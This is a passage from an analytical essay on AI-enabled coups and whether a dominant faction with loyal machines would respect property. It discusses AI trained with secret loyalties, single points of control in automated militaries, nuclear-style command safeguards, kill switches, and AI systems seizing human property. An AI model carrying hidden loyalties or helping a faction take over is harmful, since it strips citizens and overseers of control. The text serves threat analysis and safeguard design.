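Owners, voters and soldiers can restrain a ruler as long as he needs something from them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end that need.

### What rulers need other people for

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these groups can refuse orders, work slowly or demand a share of the proceeds. Earlier changes in weapons moved power from one group to another, as when armoured cavalry strengthened landowners, but the winners still depended on many people. If AI could do the work of all three groups, the faction that controlled it might not depend on anyone else.

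In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that took power by force. Discontent became so widespread that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government, because they needed the rest of society to cooperate to keep the country functioning. Davidson thinks a government with sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. An automated economy would then work like the gold mine in the earlier example of a commander who seizes property, because the ruler would lose little when owners stopped paying taxes.

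Victorious rebel leaders often share power with commanders who could overthrow them. Davidson and colleagues expect that a coup leader with loyal machines could eventually replace even his closest supporters. That would remove the main reason for an elite bargain.

The argument is a forecast about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It assumes AI better than top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems, and able to control robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they acknowledge that robots are still a long way from matching people at every task.

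### Who could gain control, and how

Davidson and colleagues worry most about coups by heads of state, military leaders and the heads of leading AI companies. They identify three developments that would make such a coup more likely.

One way AI could concentrate coercive power is if institutions replace their staff with AI systems that openly put one person's instructions first. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military machines obey him can look proper.

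AI systems could also be trained to have secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve the army or the government but favour someone else at a critical moment. Executives at AI companies would have the best opportunity to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI and few employees are left to notice. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would still be very difficult. They expect it to become easier, although detection methods will improve too.

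Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. Rising costs or a single government project could also reduce the number of developers. People with exclusive access might not need an automated army, because they could use AI to outmanoeuvre their opponents in ordinary politics. In Hungary, Orbán's government redirected a large amount of property through laws and contracts alone.

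### How much of the army would have to obey

Coup plotters have rarely needed the support of most of an army. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson draws on, explains why plotters try to make their victory look certain from the start. Davidson told Filan that secret control of 10 percent of a country's military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing.

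Baker and colleagues' coup model can show how partial automation might affect whether a coup succeeds. In the earlier example, a coup could succeed only if it needed at most 20 percent of the potential participants. Suppose an army has 100 equally strong units and a coup needs 40 of them. The table shows what happens if machines replace 25 of the units.

| Automated units | Human-led units the plotter needs | Share of human-led units | Result |
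|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 40% | Fails |
| 25, which obey the plotter | 15 of 75 | 20% | Can succeed |
| 25, which take no part | 40 of 75 | 53% | Fails |

Automating a quarter of this army makes a coup possible if the machines obey the plotter, but harder than before if they take no part. The effect therefore depends heavily on the rules that the makers build into the machines.

Davidson and colleagues want military AI that sometimes refuses orders, even when a commander insists they are legal. They admit this will be hard. Existing military systems only follow instructions, while their human operators are responsible for obeying the law, and many people would be reluctant to let a weapon decide a constitutional question.

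### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) describes an army as a network in which each level turns a broad order into narrower ones for the level below. The network works because subordinates nearly always obey, but they can also question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, as many soldiers and police in Seoul in effect did in 2024. One corrupt or mistaken superior therefore doesn't automatically control everyone below him.

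Automation removes this independence one level at a time. In one emerging arrangement, the crew of a single aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace human pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could later take over directing the others. If armies repeated this at every level, one person's orders would pass through the whole force without resistance. A hacker, a plotter or a malfunctioning AI system could then take over the whole force through a single point of control. The danger grows as fewer people control a decisive share of the force, so it begins well before full automation.

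Countries with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem, because a handful of people control overwhelming force. Torges divides their safeguards into three kinds. *Integrity of command* means that weapons respond only to genuine orders. Commanders can use cryptographic codes to prove that an order is genuine. *Containment* limits how much of the force anyone can access through a single command post or technical flaw. *Soundness of command* is a check on genuine orders from the top. It can require a second person's consent, or allow subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

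Containment can reduce the risk of a takeover, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking over a system that controls an entire force. If the army divides the force among ten separate systems, each with an independent 5 percent risk, and the intruder needs three of them, his chance falls to about 1.2 percent. If all ten systems share the same flaw, his chance returns to 5 percent.

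This kind of containment does not stop a president who sends a genuine order to all ten systems. Only soundness of command limits him, and Torges points out that commanders often resist it for that reason. They have a strong incentive to pay for protection against hackers and forged orders, which threaten their control. But a rule that lets someone else block their orders reduces that control, and introducing it usually requires their consent.

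Property owners need soundness of command most, because political control of the military depends on it. Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will accept such limits while none of them knows who would otherwise end up in control. The parties in Massachusetts may have accepted equal banking laws for a similar reason. A leader who already expects to control the machines has much less reason to agree, so a legislature would probably have to impose the limits while he still needed its money or votes.

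### Obstacles to taking control

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, argues that seizing power by force would be much harder than many AI researchers suggest. He is writing about rogue AI, so only some of his points apply to human factions. For example, he doubts that people would be careless enough to give AI the power to defeat an army, but a president who expected the AI to obey him might do so deliberately. There is also no doubt that some people want to seize power.

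Steckler's points about military equipment do apply to a faction using AI. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its weapons need people to operate them and aren't connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it. Even the drones need people to switch them on or launch them. A faction that wanted to use this equipment would still have to persuade its crews.

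Armies also replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. During a long changeover to AI, a plotter would still need many human officers, and his opponents would have time to notice what was happening.

Steckler accepts that a determined opponent might overcome any one obstacle but thinks anyone is unlikely to overcome them all. A plotter who faced five independent obstacles, with an even chance of passing each, would succeed about 3 percent of the time. But the obstacles probably aren't independent, because a faction with much better AI would have an advantage at several of them. Dispersed weapons also protect a government only if their crews are willing to fight for it, and Davidson's scenario requires the crews only to stay in their bases.

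Manufacturing capacity is another limit. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the United States would have to expand manufacturing enormously and develop substitutes for Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones. The best object-detection models that can run on a small drone's computer perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. He expects that a total war against an equally strong opponent would lower most of the barriers to military AI, but some technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve. These constraints make it hard to build a large private army in secret. However, a coup might need far fewer machines than a war with China, so the constraints offer less protection at home than abroad.

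### Rivals with similar technology

Davidson and colleagues agree that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally capable AI. Military AI appears to be spreading. Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI are reducing the American military's advantage and helping smaller states and armed groups fight stronger opponents. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warns that adversaries can copy abilities from publicly released models without breaking into the Pentagon's systems.

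A victor who expects new rivals has more reason to share power, as the earlier calculation about two armed leaders showed. But property owners are protected from their own government only if other people in the same country also have capable AI systems. If China matched American military AI, an American owner would be no safer from the American government. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recommend in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that democracies spread data centres among themselves and keep advanced AI available to many parties, both within and across countries.

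The 2026 war between the United States and Iran also suggests that better targeting does not guarantee political control. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Steckler, but they struggled to turn the bombing into good strategic results. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, similarly concludes that air power failed even with the help of AI. The war is a limited guide to coups because Iran had its own army and government, whereas a president who turned the army on his own country would already control its ministries and police.

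### What armies use in late 2026

AI is already important in choosing targets. In the Iran war, American commanders used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's targeting system, Maven, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

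People still take part in these decisions, but they may have little time to judge. If ten people shared 5,000 targets over a twelve-hour shift, each would have less than a minute and a half per target. Keating (2026) contrasts the usual hopes for human oversight with an alarming incident during the Iran war in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Those hopes rest on people like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that an apparent American missile launch was a false alarm. A person who approves a machine's suggestions every minute is poorly placed to make that kind of judgement.

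Robot armies that could replace soldiers are predicted but do not yet exist. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed vehicles and aircraft a year, but human pilots steer most of them. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot so that the enemy cannot jam the signal.

The United States plans to put its drones under more unified command. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service would also create its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

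The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would reorganise people and equipment but would not by itself make any drone autonomous. Its effect on the concentration of power depends on how much of the force one commander could direct and who could stop that commander. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. But if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" under the memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Using that option to create much of the command without Congress's authorisation would weaken one of the main civilian checks on it.

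### Companies and international rules

Governments depend on private companies for the most capable AI, which gives those companies some power to refuse government demands. Anthropic tried to enforce limits on how the Pentagon used Claude. After a dispute over those limits, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026, as Kane and Chaudhry report in War on the Rocks.

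Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several companies, partly so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems cannot spread through the whole force. But a government with eight suppliers can more easily do without a company that refuses to help with something illegal. To stop the government, all eight would have to refuse, and each would be tempted to take a contract that another had turned down.

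Dependence on outside experts can also leave a government unable to check what it buys. Davidson and colleagues fear that a leading AI company might one day be the only organisation able to inspect its own systems. Kane and Chaudhry find that the Pentagon did not add enough evaluators, equipment or lawyers to match the increase in suppliers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of military AI.

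In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under a United Nations weapons convention agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Even a binding treaty on the use of these weapons in war might not settle whom a country's own machines should obey when its president and parliament give conflicting orders.

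## Whether a dominant faction would still respect property

If the machines obey one small faction and nobody else in the country can resist them, the faction could take any house, company or bank account it wanted. North and colleagues did not study this situation, so predictions about it apply their theory but are not among their findings.

### What the theory predicts

In the theory, armed elites leave one another's property alone because they might lose a fight, fighting is expensive, and new rivals could later displace the winner. Overwhelming force weakens each of these reasons. In the earlier one-time example, the weaker side could gain nothing by threatening war once its chance of winning fell below about 7 percent. If one faction had a decisive lead in military AI, everyone else's chance of winning would probably be well below that.

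The table uses the earlier example of two leaders who share 100 a year. It shows the most that the weaker leader could keep, assuming that the stronger one is certain to win and that sharing power makes the stronger one safe from new rivals.

| One-off cost of conquest | If a lone winner's yearly risk of displacement is 5% | 1% | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51 | 28 | 20 |
| 50 | 36 | 13 | 5 |
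| 10 | 32 | 9 | 1 |

When the stronger leader would lose little by conquering the weaker one, only his fear of later rivals holds him back. That fear protects the weaker leader only if sharing power reduces the danger. If the stronger leader faced the same 5 percent risk whether or not he shared power, the 32 in the bottom row would fall to about 1.5. A faction that trusted its machines more than its partners would not expect sharing power to make it much safer.

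The prospects are no better for people outside the elite. In van Besouw and colleagues' model, the elite's best tax rate is 1 − α, where α measures how strongly output responds to people's effort. If α is 0.5, the best rate is 50 percent. If machines did nearly all the work and α fell to 0.02, the best rate would be 98 percent, because the elite would lose almost nothing if the tax discouraged people from working.

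Khan's theory leaves more room for unarmed people to defend what they own, since they can harm opponents without weapons. A strike would hurt only the strikers if nobody needed their work, but sabotage might still be effective. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the writer Guive Assadi points out to Daniel Filan that a computer is much easier to break than a piece of land. Filan replies that owners will guard computers better as the machines become more valuable.

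On both theories, a dominant faction would have fewer reasons for restraint, but it would still need a reason to take other people's property. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about concentrated power in general, arguing that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it.

### When elites no longer need the population

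In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores how that could happen and presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

Carvalho compares a future AI elite with feudal lords. A lord specialised in violence and could not grow his own food, so he needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith. Industrial elites later needed workers, and accepted democracy and the welfare state partly to prevent strikes and revolts. If AI and robots replaced the workers, elites would lose their material interest in the population's health and education. Surveillance could also make revolts less likely. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems helped quell it.

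He also thinks rich families might withdraw from the market. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and pays taxes on its profits and wages. It could instead use the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. The government would then have no sales, wages or profits to tax.

This escape would work only against a weak government. A faction that controlled the army could take the factory and the robots too, so rich owners outside the faction would be no safer than anyone else. A self-sufficient elite would also have less use for most of what other people own, with the likely exception of scarce natural resources. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that if AI systems ran a separate economy, it could come into conflict with the human one over energy, land and minerals. It then sets aside the case in which AI disregards human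 property rights, because no redistribution policy would matter in it.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments that live on oil have less reason to educate their people or help them prosper, because they do not depend on taxing them. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect, but stronger, since AI can also replace the officials and soldiers whom oil states still need.

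The record of oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt. Norway also shared its oil wealth widely, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

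The Gulf cases fit the theory of limited access orders, since rulers shared income with people who could endanger them. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would frighten a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. But their evidence is about public spending, and a ruler who neglects schools may still leave houses and farms alone.

*Position* (2026) recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The paper is wrong that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and Oman's record weakens the paper's claim that resource income makes states neglect their people. A dominant faction could also repeal an early tax law or keep the money, so early laws would help more if they changed who controlled the machines.

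### Losing ground without losing title

Owners can also lose their position without anyone taking their property. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how this might happen in a peaceful economy where AI systems own property and compete with people.

The essay's main example is the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled politics when the industrial revolution began. Factories and railways then created new fortunes, mostly for other people. According to the essay, today's owners will probably have similar trouble. An index fund holds shares in established companies, while much of the growth may come from new ones that the public cannot buy. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so they can control it without owning it.

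Repeated small losses can take most of the original owners' share of the economy. If they lose 1 percent of their remaining share in each round of investment, they will have about 37 percent of their original share after a hundred rounds. If they lose 10 percent each time, they will have about 35 percent after ten.

The owners may grow richer throughout. If the economy became ten times larger during those hundred rounds, their 37 percent would be worth 3.7 times what they started with. The essay accepts that people could live much better than now even as their share shrank towards zero. Their property would be secure in the usual sense, but it would give them less and less influence.

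The historical example is also less clear than the essay suggests. In the comments, one reader points out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that this average leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution and land reform.

A human faction could deliberately cause the same decline by reserving new companies, computer chips and power stations for itself, and it might not need force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could buy land and rare minerals before anyone else recognised their importance. The sellers would have agreed to every sale, and the lead could become permanent.

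### Fear of being next

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, gives the most developed argument for restraint. Assadi thinks AI systems that owned property would respect human property, because seizing it would make their own property less secure. Some of his reasoning also applies to people.

One of Assadi's examples is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war with Alaska. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear having their property taken next. People would then work and invest less, and the whole country would be poorer.

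The states are roughly equals, however, and Alaskans do useful work. In the interview, Filan suggests that AI systems could take property from everyone who produces nothing and spare those who are useful. Assadi replies that a useful system may one day become obsolete, so it should fear a rule that lets others rob the useless. Weaker systems might also respond to a seizure by refusing to work for the same pay, which would make the seizure expensive even for the strongest systems.

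People have more reason than machines to worry about becoming useless. A general in the winning faction will grow old, may lose favour and probably wants his children to inherit his house, so he gains from a rule that protects people who no longer contribute. But a rule that covers only former insiders would be enough for him, and it would not protect a farmer who never belonged to the faction.

Germany after 1933 shows that a dominant faction can seize some owners' property for years while sparing others, because few of the owners the Nazis spared defended the victims. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen wrongly thought he was safe, and by the time he broke with Hitler he could do nothing to stop the regime.

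A leader who does not need partners has no reason to fear being the next to lose property. At the end of AXRP's interview, Assadi concedes that his argument would fail for a single AI, or a well-coordinated group of AIs, that rapidly outgrew the rest of the economy and did not depend on it. A human faction with loyal machines could be in the same position.

Human leaders die, so a leader who wants his children to keep his fortune needs machines, officials or courts that will follow his rules after his death. This gives even an unchallenged ruler some reason to build lasting institutions, though he could limit their protection to his own family.

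Assadi's argument is also stronger against taking all of a group's property than against taking part of it. President Thomas Jefferson encouraged Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which needs less land, and pressed them to sell most of the rest. Assadi thinks this policy was economically rational, though not necessarily just. He considers Andrew Jackson's later removal of the Cherokees irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight. The risk of such resistance would not deter a faction whose future victims could not fight.

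Most conquerors did not take everything. Some Indian royal houses, for instance, kept their lands under British rule. Assadi's clearest exception is Tasmania, where British settlers had far better technology and found no government to negotiate with. He thinks AI systems are less likely to seize human property if they develop gradually within the same legal system as people. A human faction would also start within that system, but it could leave once it no longer needed the courts.

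Filan also warns that one seizure could set off others. He imagines many AI systems, each with perhaps a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property. If a hundred such systems acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39 percent. Once one had, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agrees that this could happen but suggests that the systems might police one another to protect property in general.

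### Markets, divided winners and foreign rivals

Seizing property can also destroy the economy that makes it valuable. Assadi gives the example of War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. He reports that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Peasants who expect soldiers to take their grain have little reason to plant more, but the civil war and the damage from the First World War also contributed to the collapse, so the figures overstate the effect of confiscation.

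A robot would plant the same amount no matter who owned the field. A faction with an automated economy would therefore lose much less by robbing people. It might still want prices and contracts to coordinate its companies, but it could limit these to insiders.

Rapid growth might also favour restraint by making generosity a smaller sacrifice. If the economy grew a hundredfold, everyone's present income would total only 1 percent of output, so the faction would gain little by taking it. Even a slightly generous ruler might leave people comfortable, but they would depend on his wishes and those of his successors. Land would be less safe than income, because its supply would not grow with the economy.

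The winners may also distrust one another. Suppose a president, an army chief and the head of an AI company each control some of the machines. None can safely rob the others, so the original theory applies among them. They would form a limited access order with a tiny coalition, and other people might get some protection by becoming their clients.

That arrangement would end if one of them gained control of all the machines. The others might foresee this and fight while they still could, as declining elites have done. Divisions within the faction would therefore protect property only while they lasted, and they could also lead to war.

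Rivalry between countries used to help ordinary people because governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. A government with an automated army and economy would respond to a foreign threat by building more machines, though it might still avoid robbing people who could help an invader. Carvalho recommends that other rich countries develop their own AI systems to preserve the international balance of power. This would protect them from the leading country, but it would not give that country's citizens any power over their government.

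### What could happen to shares, land and public funds

A dominant faction could reserve property for its members, leave everyone's titles in place but make them worthless, or preserve property rights for everyone. The table shows how each choice would affect three kinds of asset.

| | Shares | Land | Public funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Property for insiders only** | The faction cancels or takes outsiders' shares | The faction takes the sites it wants, and others stay only with its permission | The fund pays for the faction and its clients |
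| **Titles kept, value lost** | New shares or taxes shrink outsiders' claims | Taxes take most of the income | The fund survives, but payments to citizens shrink |
| **General rights preserved** | Every shareholder can enforce the same claims | The state must compensate any owner whose land it takes | Fixed rules decide who gets paid |

The faction would most likely reserve property rights for its own members if they could still hurt one another, since each would demand protection for himself. This outcome is also the closest to an ordinary limited access order.

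A ruler who wants to avoid resistance may prefer to take value from owners while leaving their titles in place, because owners then have no obvious moment to react. Suppose outsiders hold 60 of a company's 100 shares. If the company issues 900 new shares to the faction for almost nothing, the outsiders keep their shares, but their stake falls from 60 percent to 6. An independent court could stop this, but one that obeyed the faction would approve it.

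A tax that treats all owners alike could still take most of the value of their land. A plot might rent for $20,000 a year as a home or $200,000 as a site for a data centre. If the government taxed all land at 95 percent of the highest rent it could earn, the tax on this plot would be $190,000 a year. A family living there could not pay that, but would keep $10,000 a year if it leased the land to a data centre. Impersonal rights would not save the family's home, because they guarantee equal treatment without limiting the tax rate.

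Public funds raise the further question of who controls the assets behind them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of supporting people after AI has replaced most human work. They arrange the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the machines and companies that produce the income:

- **Philanthropy:** the owners of the machines give money away voluntarily, so citizens control nothing.
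- **Universal basic income:** the government pays everyone cash. Citizens have only their votes.
- **A sovereign wealth fund:** the state owns shares and uses the dividends for citizens. Alaska's fund pays them cash, while Norway's pays for public services.
- **Universal basic capital:** each citizen owns shares and can vote them.
- **Universal basic capital with kill switches:** each citizen also has a device that can shut down or even destroy some of the equipment.

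Some people fear that a basic income would not last once voters' work had lost its value. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people who do not work, including the elderly and the disabled. Taxpayers keep paying partly because the legal system punishes those who evade taxes. That comparison assumes a government strong enough to punish any taxpayer, and nobody could punish a dominant faction. Pensioners can also vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

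A sovereign fund gives the state more control over companies, but that would not help citizens if a dominant faction controlled the state. The faction could also take the fund easily because it is in one place, and might only need to change the rules, as Hungary's government did with private pension savings. Universal basic capital would spread ownership among millions of people, but a faction could still order banks and share registries to change their records. Shares in foreign companies would be safer if their owners held them abroad, under courts the faction did not control.

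Kill switches are the only one of these proposals that could work without a court. Trammell and Ho offer them as an extreme illustration and warn of immense risks if governments introduced them badly. In Khan's terms, the switches would give citizens holding power. Suppose the machines produce 100 a year and citizens can permanently disable 40 percent of them. If all citizens used their switches after a seizure, the faction would be left with 60, so it would do better to let citizens keep any amount below 40. If only a quarter of citizens were willing to use their switches, they could defend only 10.

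A faction with much better AI might disable the switches first. It would also have a strong reason to seize the machines before anyone installed the switches. Like a tax law, the switches would have to be in place before the faction became dominant.

General rights might survive if AI systems refused to carry out unlawful seizures. A comment on the essay *On owning galaxies* suggests that AI systems may keep following their written specifications, which are unlikely to require obedience to every order from a chief executive. If the systems would not evict a family without a valid court order, the family's home would be safer even under a hostile ruler. But the ruler would then lack overwhelming force for unlawful evictions, and the family's safety would depend on his being unable to retrain the systems or replace the judges.
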